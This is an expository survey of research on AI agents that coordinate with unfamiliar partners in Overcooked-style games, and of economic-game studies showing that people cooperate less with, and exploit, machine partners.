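Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the human-aware learner. Each person played in all five kitchens. Teams with the human-aware learner scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, these teams also outscored pairs of people.

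These figures leave out 41 games, including many in which people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. When those games were included, the advantage over the population-trained agent held, but the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Some future users will also test a machine's limits, so the second analysis deserves as much weight as the first.

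The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person was standing in the way. People learned this and moved aside, which the proxy could not do. A self-play agent's score with people therefore depends partly on how well they accommodate it. The human-aware learner's advantage also shrank in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitator was a poor model of human play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later confirmed that models trained on these recordings don't capture the full range of human play.

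### A clash over one onion

Conventions in a kitchen can be much less obvious than a choice of lever. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that had each trained separately by self-play across many kitchens. They placed each agent in the same situation in Counter Circuit, holding an onion just below the right-hand pot and facing left. Some tended to keep moving left, while others tended to turn up towards the pot and use it.

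An agent carrying an onion can stop at the right-hand pot or walk past it, and either choice can be part of an efficient routine. Problems arise when its partner has learned to expect the other choice. A partner from a training run in which the onion always goes into that pot at this moment may set off for a dish to collect the soup, while the agent walks past the pot still holding the missing onion. If the agent instead stops to use the pot, it blocks the corridor for a partner who is following close behind and expects it to keep moving.

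Zhang and colleagues' agents split in a similar way in Coordination Ring. With an onion in the bottom left corner, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. These agents had practised in a great variety of kitchens, so varied surroundings alone do not remove conventions. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had found that their self-play agents usually expected traffic to flow one way for any given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agents kept walking into them until the person gave way.

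### How far this is overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. The usual remedy is more varied data. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that their human-aware learner did well only because the imitator's erratic play led it into more varied situations, whether or not that play resembled a person's. Their reason was that the population-trained agent and the joint planner had also failed.

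Later evidence gives the idea more support. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents in each of the same kitchens. They then trained ten more that started their practice games from situations collected when different agents played together. The second group still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not learn other agents' conventions by playing with them.

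| Kitchen | Standard: own partner | Standard: stranger | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varying the starting situations removed nearly all of the loss in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Many of the failures therefore occurred simply because a stranger's slightly different route or timing led an agent into a situation it had never practised. The test was generous, because the starting situations came from games among the same agents that later served as strangers. A considerable gap remained in Coordination Ring, where either direction of travel is a workable choice.

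Neither problem shows up in an agent's score with its own partner. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents scored 200 with their own partners, almost the same as Gessler and colleagues' standard agents. With strangers, Kang's agents scored only 10, while Gessler's scored 138.

Gessler and colleagues separate the two causes with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. One player presses any of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whether the number is odd or even shows the animal, whichever button was pressed, so the players need no convention. Self-play agents still failed with new partners because they had overfitted, learning only the bulbs that their own partner used. Wider practice fixes this, and an agent that had practised with a partner that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

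Training on more varied situations does not solve the lever game, because the right lever depends on the partner. An agent that always pulls lever 4 can understand the task fully, yet no amount of practice with copies of itself will show it what a stranger will pull. The same problem arises in kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed so that only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button to show the recipe to the other, at a penalty, but self-play pairs avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter. In the simplest of these kitchens, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, since wrong dishes lose points. Training from varied starting states raised the score with strangers only to −17.

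Greater skill alone does not solve the problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control the cooks. When told to score as high as possible in self-play, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies of themselves and with strangers. When told to work well with strangers, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that scored 138 with their own copies in that same simple kitchen and 137 with separately written ones. The models could not see programs from other runs in either case, so the difference came from the goal they were given. When told to work with strangers, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against. The models' shared training data may also have helped them make similar choices.

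Agents that coordinate well with each other may still coordinate poorly with people. In Hanabi, agents trained with Forkel and colleagues' method averaged 24.43 points when playing with each other. When Chirra and colleagues paired them with programs trained on human games, the average fell to 11.64. With a program that follows a set of conventions popular among human players, it was 4.41. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the convention-following program when the model received no description of the conventions, and 20.25 when it did. The model could already recall most of the conventions from its training, which may have raised even the first score.

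## Training agents for unfamiliar partners and places

A self-play agent practises with one partner and, in most experiments, in one kitchen. Researchers have tried to widen that practice by changing the partner, the kitchen, or both. They want the agent to work well with a stranger at their first meeting, which is called zero-shot coordination.

### Varying the partner

Separate runs of self-play produce different partners because each run tends to settle on its own conventions. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents for *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They kept three copies of each agent: one untrained, one saved when it reached half its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 copies, a method the researchers called fictitious co-play. The copies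 had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adjust to them.

The weaker copies cost nothing extra, since self-play produces them on the way to the finished agent. They made a large difference to the average number of soups a pair delivered per game:

| Partner in the test | Practised with all copies | Practised with finished copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
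| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that has only worked with experts probably learns to rely on its partner's contribution and learns little about how to act without it.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or an agent trained with an imitator of human play (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. It used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

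The agent trained on human data lost, but it might have done better with more recordings. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the imitator.

Random restarts do not guarantee different conventions, so other researchers reward difference directly. Zhao, Song and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, add a bonus that grows with the entropy, or spread, of the population's average choice of action. If half the agents go left at a junction and half go right, the average is evenly split and the bonus is high. However, the bonus is equally high if every agent picks left or right at random, and such a population has no conventions to learn from.

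Agents can also differ in ways that don't matter. Two cooks, for example, may divide the work identically but walk different routes that never cross. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* therefore counts a new convention as different if a player who follows it scores badly with players who follow the existing ones.

Zhang and colleagues later compared such populations on a scale where 0 means all the agents act alike. The independent self-play agents used in fictitious co-play averaged 0.31 over the five standard kitchens, the entropy-rewarded population 0.34, and the agents with incompatible conventions 0.43. But a population that looks varied on average can still contain near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the kitchen that separates the cooks, the two most similar entropy-rewarded agents differed by only 0.005.

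Some methods don't need a ready-made population of partners. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, an agent trains with a copy of itself that makes some of its moves at random. A second network predicts the partner's next action and passes the prediction to the agent. This method is called noisy self-play in the rest of this section.

Generative models produce new partners from recordings of earlier ones. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of play into a short list of numbers and then predicts the player's next actions from that list. Once the network is trained, researchers can give it a different list to get a partner whose style may fall between the recorded ones. The network can't produce a style far from all the recorded ones.

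More elaborate ways of varying training partners have not clearly beaten fictitious co-play, a simpler method. When Kang and colleagues tested separately trained agents together in four kitchens, fictitious co-play outscored entropy-rewarded populations, noisy self-play and a generative method in every kitchen. The number of partners may matter as much as how they differ. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* argues that earlier work focused on diversity in small populations and neglected the potential benefits of larger ones.

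### Varying the place

All of these agents had practised in the kitchen where researchers tested them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent only with copies of itself while constantly changing the kitchen.

The program that generates the kitchens starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It checks that the cooks can reach what they need, so every kitchen is solvable. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens.

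Practising in many kitchens may help prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. An agent that knows only one kitchen can memorise movements, such as going to the third square from the left and pressing a button. That routine fails if someone moves the pot or a partner blocks the square. An agent that has practised in thousands of kitchens has to find the pot each time, so it may treat an unfamiliar partner's detour as one more new situation.

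The agents' movements support this explanation. In Counter Circuit, where the cooks can walk either way around a central counter, one ordinary self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled to work together. An agent trained across kitchens moved around more evenly, used both pots, and could work with either self-play agent.

Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a much simpler game, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must reach different goals. The best possible score is 0.955. Agents trained with randomly placed goals and starting positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on an arrangement they had never seen. When the researchers added a second pair of goals, which raised the number of equally good solutions from two to four, the score fell to 0.404. That was still better than the scores of agents trained through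 fictitious co-play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083), even though those agents had trained on that exact arrangement. Varying the arrangement during training removed much of the problem of conventions, but it helped less when there were more conventions to choose from.

The agents also needed memory, which lets an agent adapt during a game to what its partner has done so far. Without it, they never scored above zero in the two-goal game.

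In *Overcooked*, the researchers held back the five standard kitchens and another 100 generated ones for testing. Fictitious co-play and noisy self-play, each trained in a single kitchen, scored zero in all 100 generated kitchens. The agent trained across kitchens did far better there, and it also beat both methods on average in the five standard kitchens, even though only those methods had trained in them. These tests cover a narrow range of new kitchens, though, because all the generated kitchens use the same five sets of walls, and the test kitchens differ from the training ones in where objects are placed.

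Eighty people then played in one of the two hardest standard kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. They scored significantly more with the agent trained across kitchens than with the fictitious co-play agent, but less than with the noisy self-play agent, which had trained in that kitchen. In the questionnaires, people rated the agent trained across kitchens best at adapting to them and least frustrating. It also collided with them least often.

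Jha and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected, because an agent that gets out of people's way and follows their plan will score less when the plan is poor. People also played with agents trained in a different single kitchen and found these the most frustrating.

Further training in a single kitchen raised an agent's score with unfamiliar partners there but lowered it in the 100 other kitchens. This suggests that practice in the owner's flat could make a household robot worse in other people's homes, unless the maker keeps a copy of the original policy.

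The first attempt to vary partners as well as kitchens failed. When Jha and colleagues kept changing the kitchens and also gave the agent a partner that made half its moves at random, the agent's average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The agent learned much more slowly, and the researchers suspected that it needed a larger network and longer training.

### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues later took up the problem in the work that the opening section used for its formal model. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines fictitious co-play with the kitchen generator. The easiest way to see how it relates to the earlier methods is to compare what each one maximises. As before, J(π, ρ, m) is the expected total reward for policy π with partner policy ρ in environment m.

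| What varies | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Partners (fictitious co-play and its relatives) | E_{ρ∼P}[J(π, ρ, m₀)] |
| Places (cross-environment cooperation) | E_{m∼M}[J(π, π, m)] |
| Both (Cross-Environment Co-Play) | E_{m∼M, ρ∼P_M}[J(π, ρ, m)] |

E is the average over whatever is written beneath it. P is a pool of partners, all trained in the single environment m₀. M is the set of environments the generator can produce. In the second row, π appears twice because the agent's partner is a copy of itself. P_M is a pool of partners trained across M. They need this broader training because a partner from P would be helpless in most of the kitchens, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

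Zhang and colleagues trained agents in two stages. They first trained self-play agents across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of each. The partner pool contained all three copies of six of these agents. In the second stage, a new agent practised with partners drawn from the pool while the kitchens kept changing.

To help the agent learn from such varied experience, they gave it a second task, which was to predict what the game would look like one step later. One part of the network reads the history of the game so far and condenses it into a summary, z. Another part uses z and the agent's own next action, a, to assign a probability to each possible next state. The prediction loss is the average of

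−log p(next state | z, a)

where the next state is the one that actually followed. If the network gave that state a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training maximises the third quantity in the table minus λ times this loss, where λ sets how much prediction counts. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the network can predict it well only if z contains information about the partner. The part of the network that chooses actions reads the same z.

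Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the scores between separately trained agents. Zhang and colleagues could also tell from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, with accuracy that was well above chance and grew as a game went on. The agent acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the upper pot needs one more and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, which the partner can then fill, but with a weak partner it tends to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

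Among human players, those the network classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked*, although the relationship was weak. The summary seems to capture general skill much better than what a particular partner intends to do next.

The clearest test of the method used a foraging game. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stand on the same goal. Zhang and colleagues changed the position of the goals, the partner, or both. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment cooperation coped with moved goals but did worse with a new partner. When both changed, only the combined method did well, scoring about twice as much as cross-environment cooperation.

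In *Overcooked*, the combined method had the highest average score when separately trained agents played together in the five standard kitchens, none of which it had trained in. It also beat cross-environment cooperation in another 100 held-out kitchens, where the methods trained in a single kitchen failed again. It did best when paired with human proxies, too.

Seventy-three people then played one short game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored significantly higher with the combined-method agent than with any of the other five, which included fictitious co-play, the entropy-rewarded population, the incompatible conventions and cross-environment cooperation. On five-point scales, they rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating, and the least likely to get in their way.

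The six did not include noisy self-play, which had beaten cross-environment cooperation and scored highest with people in the study by Jha and colleagues. The combined method has also beaten cross-environment cooperation with people, but it has not been compared with noisy self-play.

### Blocking, steering and inferring

Three other recent methods widen an agent's experience without changing the kitchen. In one, Kang and colleagues make ordinary partners take unusual routes. They pick a situation for the partner to avoid, such as standing in a particular part of a corridor, and subtract from the partner's reward a penalty that grows as it gets closer to that situation. The partner still earns a reward for delivering soup, so it finds another way to do so. The agent in training receives the normal reward and never learns which situation is penalised.

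Some situations are poor choices to block. An agent learns little from a partner that has to avoid picking up a plate, because that partner can't serve anything. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much blocking each situation lowers the expected score, and choose which one to block with a probability proportional to exp(−β × drop). At first β is 0 and all situations are equally likely. By the end of training β is 1, so a situation that lowers the expected score by two points when blocked is chosen only about 14% as often as one that doesn't lower it.

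Blocking worked especially well in the game where four agents have to cover four goals. Agents trained separately with this method scored 957 together, almost as much as with their own training partners, while agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 236. In Counter Circuit, the score with unfamiliar partners fell from 168 to 38 when the agent no longer practised with blocked partners, and to 69 when it practised only with them. The agent evidently needs to practise with both good ordinary partners and blocked ones.

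Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of the five standard kitchens, without knowing which agent was which. State blocking gave the highest scores in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per soup, and the best ratings for coordination. However, some of this advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers set the size of the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, while the other methods mostly used one setting throughout.

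A second approach, described in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), rewards agents for helping their teammates do something useful, because an agent can cope with many partners without making any team especially good. One network estimates how likely a teammate is to take a valuable action in the next few steps. Another makes the same estimate but also receives the agent's latest action as an input. If the second estimate is higher, the agent earns the difference as a bonus. Rewarding handovers themselves works less well, because agents can earn points by passing an item back and forth.

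This bonus and another for diversity produce a pool of teams of differing quality. Another network learns to recognise which of these teams the current play resembles. The final agent receives extra reward whenever play becomes more like that of the better teams, so Sheng and Paleja call the method team steering.

Thirty people took part in tests of the steering agent. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other twenty played in pairs with an agent, a setup that is rare in this field. Each played in three kitchens with the steering agent, an agent trained with an entropy-rewarded population, and one trained with generated partners.

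| Team and kitchen | Steering | Entropy-rewarded population | Generated partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

Steering was significantly better in only these two of the six combinations of team size and kitchen. With ten people or pairs in each condition, the study could easily have missed moderate differences elsewhere. The advantage in Pipeline makes sense because onions there have to pass through a chain of steps before anyone earns a reward, so the bonus for helping a teammate gives the agent an earlier signal to learn from. In the three-agent version of that kitchen, though, the trained agents still did worse than a simple human-designed plan. People also trusted their human teammates more than the machine.

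In the third method, the agent tries to identify its partner's type during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* sorts recorded play into types and trains one agent to respond suitably to each. During a live game, the agent uses each type to predict the partner's next action. It then multiplies each type's weight by p^η, where p is the probability of the partner's actual action under that type and η sets the speed of learning. The agent responds to the type with the largest weight.

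On its own, this rule responds slowly when a partner changes tactics. Suppose that η is 1 and there are two types, A and B. For 100 moves, A gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.2. A's weight is now 3^100 times B's. If the partner then switches to playing like B, so that the two probabilities are reversed, B needs about another 100 moves to catch up. The method avoids this by redistributing a small share of the total weight equally among the types after every move. With a share of 2%, B's weight never falls much below 1.5%, and B takes the lead four moves after the switch.

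The researchers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. Without redistribution, the agent failed to update its estimate and lost reward in the second half. Redistribution can't help with a partner who resembles none of the known types, since the agent can at best respond to the nearest one.

In a study with 119 people, the method achieved higher team scores than both an agent trained with generated partners and one trained directly with the original population. But with simulated partners in a kitchen that separates the cooks, it scored 57, while the directly trained agent scored 79. An agent that practices with unskilled partners in such a kitchen completes few dishes, so it has little success to learn from.

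Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, also build adaptation into the agent. They reward it for developing skills that look similar across similar partners but remain distinct from one another. They report that the agent outperformed earlier population-based methods when paired with simulated partners and human proxies.

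### Partners or places

Jha and colleagues concluded that varying the environment can improve coordination with new partners more than varying the partners does. Kang and colleagues later ran both kinds of method and got a different picture. These are their average scores for separately trained agents of the same kind:

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play (partners) | Cross-environment cooperation (places) | State blocking |
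|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |

In three of the four kitchens, agents trained with varied partners did better than agents trained across varied kitchens, and in two they did much better. The agents trained across kitchens may have done worse because those kitchens varied too little. They didn't lack training, since they had 3 billion steps and the fictitious co-play agents had 30 million. Kang and colleagues list five environments for cross-environment cooperation. That number may refer to the five sets of walls from which the generator builds its kitchens, or the agent may have seen only five kitchens, which would be a much weaker version of the method.

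Neither comparison tests the methods under equal conditions. The agents trained in one kitchen had practised in the test kitchen, while those trained across kitchens also had to cope with a new one. Each agent in the table plays with others of its own kind, so the columns differ in partners as well as in method.

Training methods can also rank differently when agents are paired with people rather than with other agents. When Kang and colleagues tested agents with separately trained partners, noisy self-play scored well below fictitious co-play, but it scored above fictitious co-play in the human study by Jha and colleagues. The two groups trained the methods differently, so the reversal may have other causes. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether rankings between agents predict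 results with people, and describes a planned test with 100 participants.

The foraging game provides the most useful evidence because it changes the place and the partner separately. Training with varied partners did not help agents when the goals moved, and agents trained in varied places were still not fully prepared for a new partner. These results fit the two causes of self-play failure described in the previous section. Training in varied places exposes an agent to many of the unfamiliar situations that a new partner would create, but an agent that has only trained with itself still has no experience of other conventions.

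The two causes overlap enough that one kind of variety can partly replace the other. In the original two-goal game, training in varied places alone brought agents close to a perfect score with strangers. It isn't clear why the same approach did so much worse in the foraging game, which also has two goals. One possible reason is that foraging agents have to choose the same goal, so two agents that each yield to the other can keep swapping goals.

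Training with varied partners is probably better for a machine that will always work in one known place. In most direct comparisons, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents trained in varied places, and with far less training. But a machine that has to work in places its makers have never seen needs training in varied places, because agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing elsewhere. A machine that will face both new partners and new places seems to need both kinds of training.

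It is still uncertain how much the partners contribute to the combined method, because its advantage over cross-environment cooperation comes partly from the prediction task, and its partner pool was no more varied than fictitious co-play's (0.30 against 0.31 on the scale described earlier). No one has compared the combined method with state blocking, although each came first in its own human study.

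### What rests on small grid kitchens

Every human study in this section used an on-screen version of *Overcooked*, and Jha et al. and Zhang et al. used the same two kitchens for theirs. The cooks move one square at a time, can usually see everything, and agree on what counts as success. The finding that practice with weak partners helps, the higher ratings for agents trained across kitchens, and the benefit of predicting the next state all rest on these conditions. The goal-covering and foraging games offer some support outside *Overcooked*, but they also use small grids, and only software agents played them.

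Timing is the most obvious simplification in such games. In Sheng and Paleja's study, the game advanced only once every player had chosen an action, so nobody could be late. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* ran the game in real time but slowed the agents, because people made only three or four moves in the time an agent could make ten. On a real robot, a late response can mean a dropped cup, and practice with an untrained partner could injure someone or break the robot. Developers would have to do much of this training in simulation and then deal with the differences between the simulated body and the real one.

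Language models offer another source of unfamiliar partners. Sheng and Paleja had GPT-5-mini play as partners with three personalities. The agreeable one was meant to hand items over readily, the extraverted one to start tasks assertively, and the neurotic one to wait cautiously. The steering agent averaged 187 points with these partners, compared with 159 for the agent trained with generated partners, 134 for the one trained with the entropy-rewarded population and 111 for fictitious co-play. These scores show that the steering agent can work with a kind of partner it never trained with, but not whether people with these personalities would play the same way.

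## How people treat a machine partner

Like the agents in the previous section, people adjust to their partners, and they may act differently once they know that their partner is a machine. In the earlier notation, a robot's score J(π, ρ, m) depends on the person's policy ρ, which can depend on what the person believes about the robot. Recordings of people working with each other, such as those behind Carroll and colleagues' human proxy, may therefore mislead developers about how people will treat a robot. If people are less considerate towards machines, the proxy will behave more considerately than the robot's real partners.

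Studies can measure whether a person expects a machine to cooperate, whether they cooperate in return, and whether they want to keep working with it. These responses often don't occur together, so measuring one is a poor way to predict the others.

Most of the evidence comes from economic games, in which people earn real money. The players' interests partly conflict, unlike those of the two cooks, who share a reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People tend to cooperate less in such games when they think their partner is a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty.

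### The cost of disclosure

A machine may get less cooperation because of what it does or because of what people think it is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated these two causes in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. Half played with another person and half with a learning program called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Within each half, the researchers told some players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the others the opposite.

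People cooperated in 46% of their decisions with the program and 41% with other people. But they cooperated less when they believed their partner was a program, whether or not it was. A program that passed as human received more cooperation than a real person did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds while the program kept it steady. When people were told they were playing with the program, they cooperated with it about ten percentage points less. This was less than people cooperated when they knew their partner was a person, until cooperation between those people fell to the same level late in the game.

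The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether the partner had cooperated or defected before. People may have started with similar expectations of both kinds of partner and then responded less generously to the machine, although the study could have missed a small difference at the start.

Some of the ten points may come from how the program reacts to people. S++ starts with an expected payoff equal to that of mutual cooperation and lowers it when it earns less. As the expected payoff falls, S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, and it fell further with people who knew they were playing with a bot. A machine that learns from people can therefore amplify a modest bias in them.

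The researchers told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human. These players behaved essentially the same as those who had not been told.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked whether society might let machines conceal that they are machines, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. Asking each partner for permission would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree on a rule in advance. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued instead that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

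Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people show less trust, fairness and cooperation when they know that an AI is making a partner's decisions, but behave normally when they are unsure. Most robots can't hide that they are machines, because the people working with them can see them. In some cases, though, people may be unsure whether an AI is in control, as with a delivery robot that might have a remote human operator.

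### Trust without reciprocity

People might withhold cooperation from a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and plan to take advantage of that. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments to tell these explanations apart (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021). Most used games that people played only once, so that nobody had a reputation to protect.

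The trust game shows the difference most clearly. One player, the opener, can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the responder. The responder can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the opener with nothing. Each point was worth two US cents. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

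| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, opener | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, responder | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People's expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any game. They behaved differently towards the two in the three situations where they could gain at a cooperative partner's expense. Two thirds of responders kept the money, knowing that the AI had already trusted them.

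At these rates, cooperation would be a losing strategy for the machine. An opener can end the game and take a safe 30 points. A human opener who trusts the responder instead averages 0.75 × 70 = 53 points, but an AI opener averages only 0.34 × 70 = 24. An agent trained on such encounters to maximise its own payoff would probably learn to stop trusting people.

The stag hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. If the partner cooperates, a player earns 100 by cooperating and only 50 by defecting, but a defector earns more than the partner. Overall, people did not cooperate significantly less with the AI than with a person. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small gap to people's lower confidence in their predictions about the AI.

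A last experiment used a game with three decisions, in which the partner could take a risk for the participant's sake with nothing extra to gain. The participant then chose between two stars each, worth a dollar, and four stars for themselves with none for the partner. When the partner had taken the risk, 43% of participants shared with a person and 22% shared with an AI. Those who took all four stars felt significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI.

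This pattern differs from ordinary prejudice against outsiders, in which people cooperate less with human strangers from another group because they expect less from them. Yasseri and colleagues describe the relation with machines as one of unequal obligations, in which people may count on a machine's cooperation but feel less bound to return it. Perhaps people don't mind being better off than a machine, or perhaps they don't see its cooperation as a sacrifice that calls for one in return.

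Whether this counts as exploitation is debatable. A program has no use for 70 points, so a responder who takes 100 may just be leaving less money with the researchers. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in further experiments by telling some players that the AI earned money for an institution. Responders still took advantage of the AI in the trust game. In chicken, where two defectors both get nothing, people cooperated more than before, but these sessions were held during the COVID-19 pandemic and the players seemed more cautious in general.

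Other researchers have handled the machine's earnings differently. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* project reviewed the instructions from more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines. In some, a real person collected the machine's payoff, while in others participants heard nothing about it or learned that nobody would receive it. A single figure for the machine penalty across these studies would combine answers to different questions. Someone usually bears a robot's losses, such as its owner or a waiting customer, but the person who gets in the robot's way may never think of that person.

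### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar stakes. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans from the earlier experiments.

| Cooperation rate | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
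|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, responder | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Neither gap in Japan was statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so some penalty may well exist there. There is stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game. The difference between the countries was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

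People in Japan who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than people in the United States, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Americans who had taken advantage of a person averaged 1.5. Guilt may be what restrains people in Japan, but the data show only that guilt and restraint are correlated. People there may also care more about their reputation, or think more readily of a human who benefits when the machine does well.

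The Japanese sessions ran in the summer of 2021, and the American ones ran earlier. Both took place before hundreds of millions of people began talking to chatbots, so the gaps may now be larger or smaller in either country.

### Wanting to continue

People can usually stop working with a machine they dislike, and its good average score matters little if they do. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this choice with a game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins in either player's colour. A player earns one point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

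The researchers trained selfish agents, which took every coin they could, and prosocial agents, which also valued the partner's reward and learned to leave the partner's coins alone. They made a clumsy version of each by having a program override half of the agent's moves. People rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score.

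In two studies, people played 12 one-minute games and compared the agents in pairs. In a third study, each person played once with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. The researchers tested how well people's own scores and their impressions of the agents each predicted their preferences.

| Study | People | Preference measured | Variation explained by score | Variation explained by impressions |
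|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Stated choice between two agents | 36% | 44% |
| 2, with no negative payoffs | 99 | Stated choice between two agents | 21% | 50% |
| 3, with no negative payoffs | 301 | Actual choice to play on with the agent or alone | 10% | 24% |

People's preferences depended mostly on how warm an agent seemed. Once warmth was accounted for, agents that seemed more competent were slightly less popular in the first two studies, and competence had no significant effect in the third. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, which makes sense in a game where a skilled selfish agent takes more of their coins. Competence would probably matter more in a task with fully shared goals, such as carrying a table.

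These agents had no face or voice, so people must have judged their warmth by how they moved and which coins they took. A robot may likewise seem warm if it leaves room at a doorway, but this also makes it easier to exploit. One participant wrote of an erratic agent, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and added that it felt "kind of bad". People may want to keep a partner because they can take advantage of it, so their willingness to continue is poor evidence of reciprocity.

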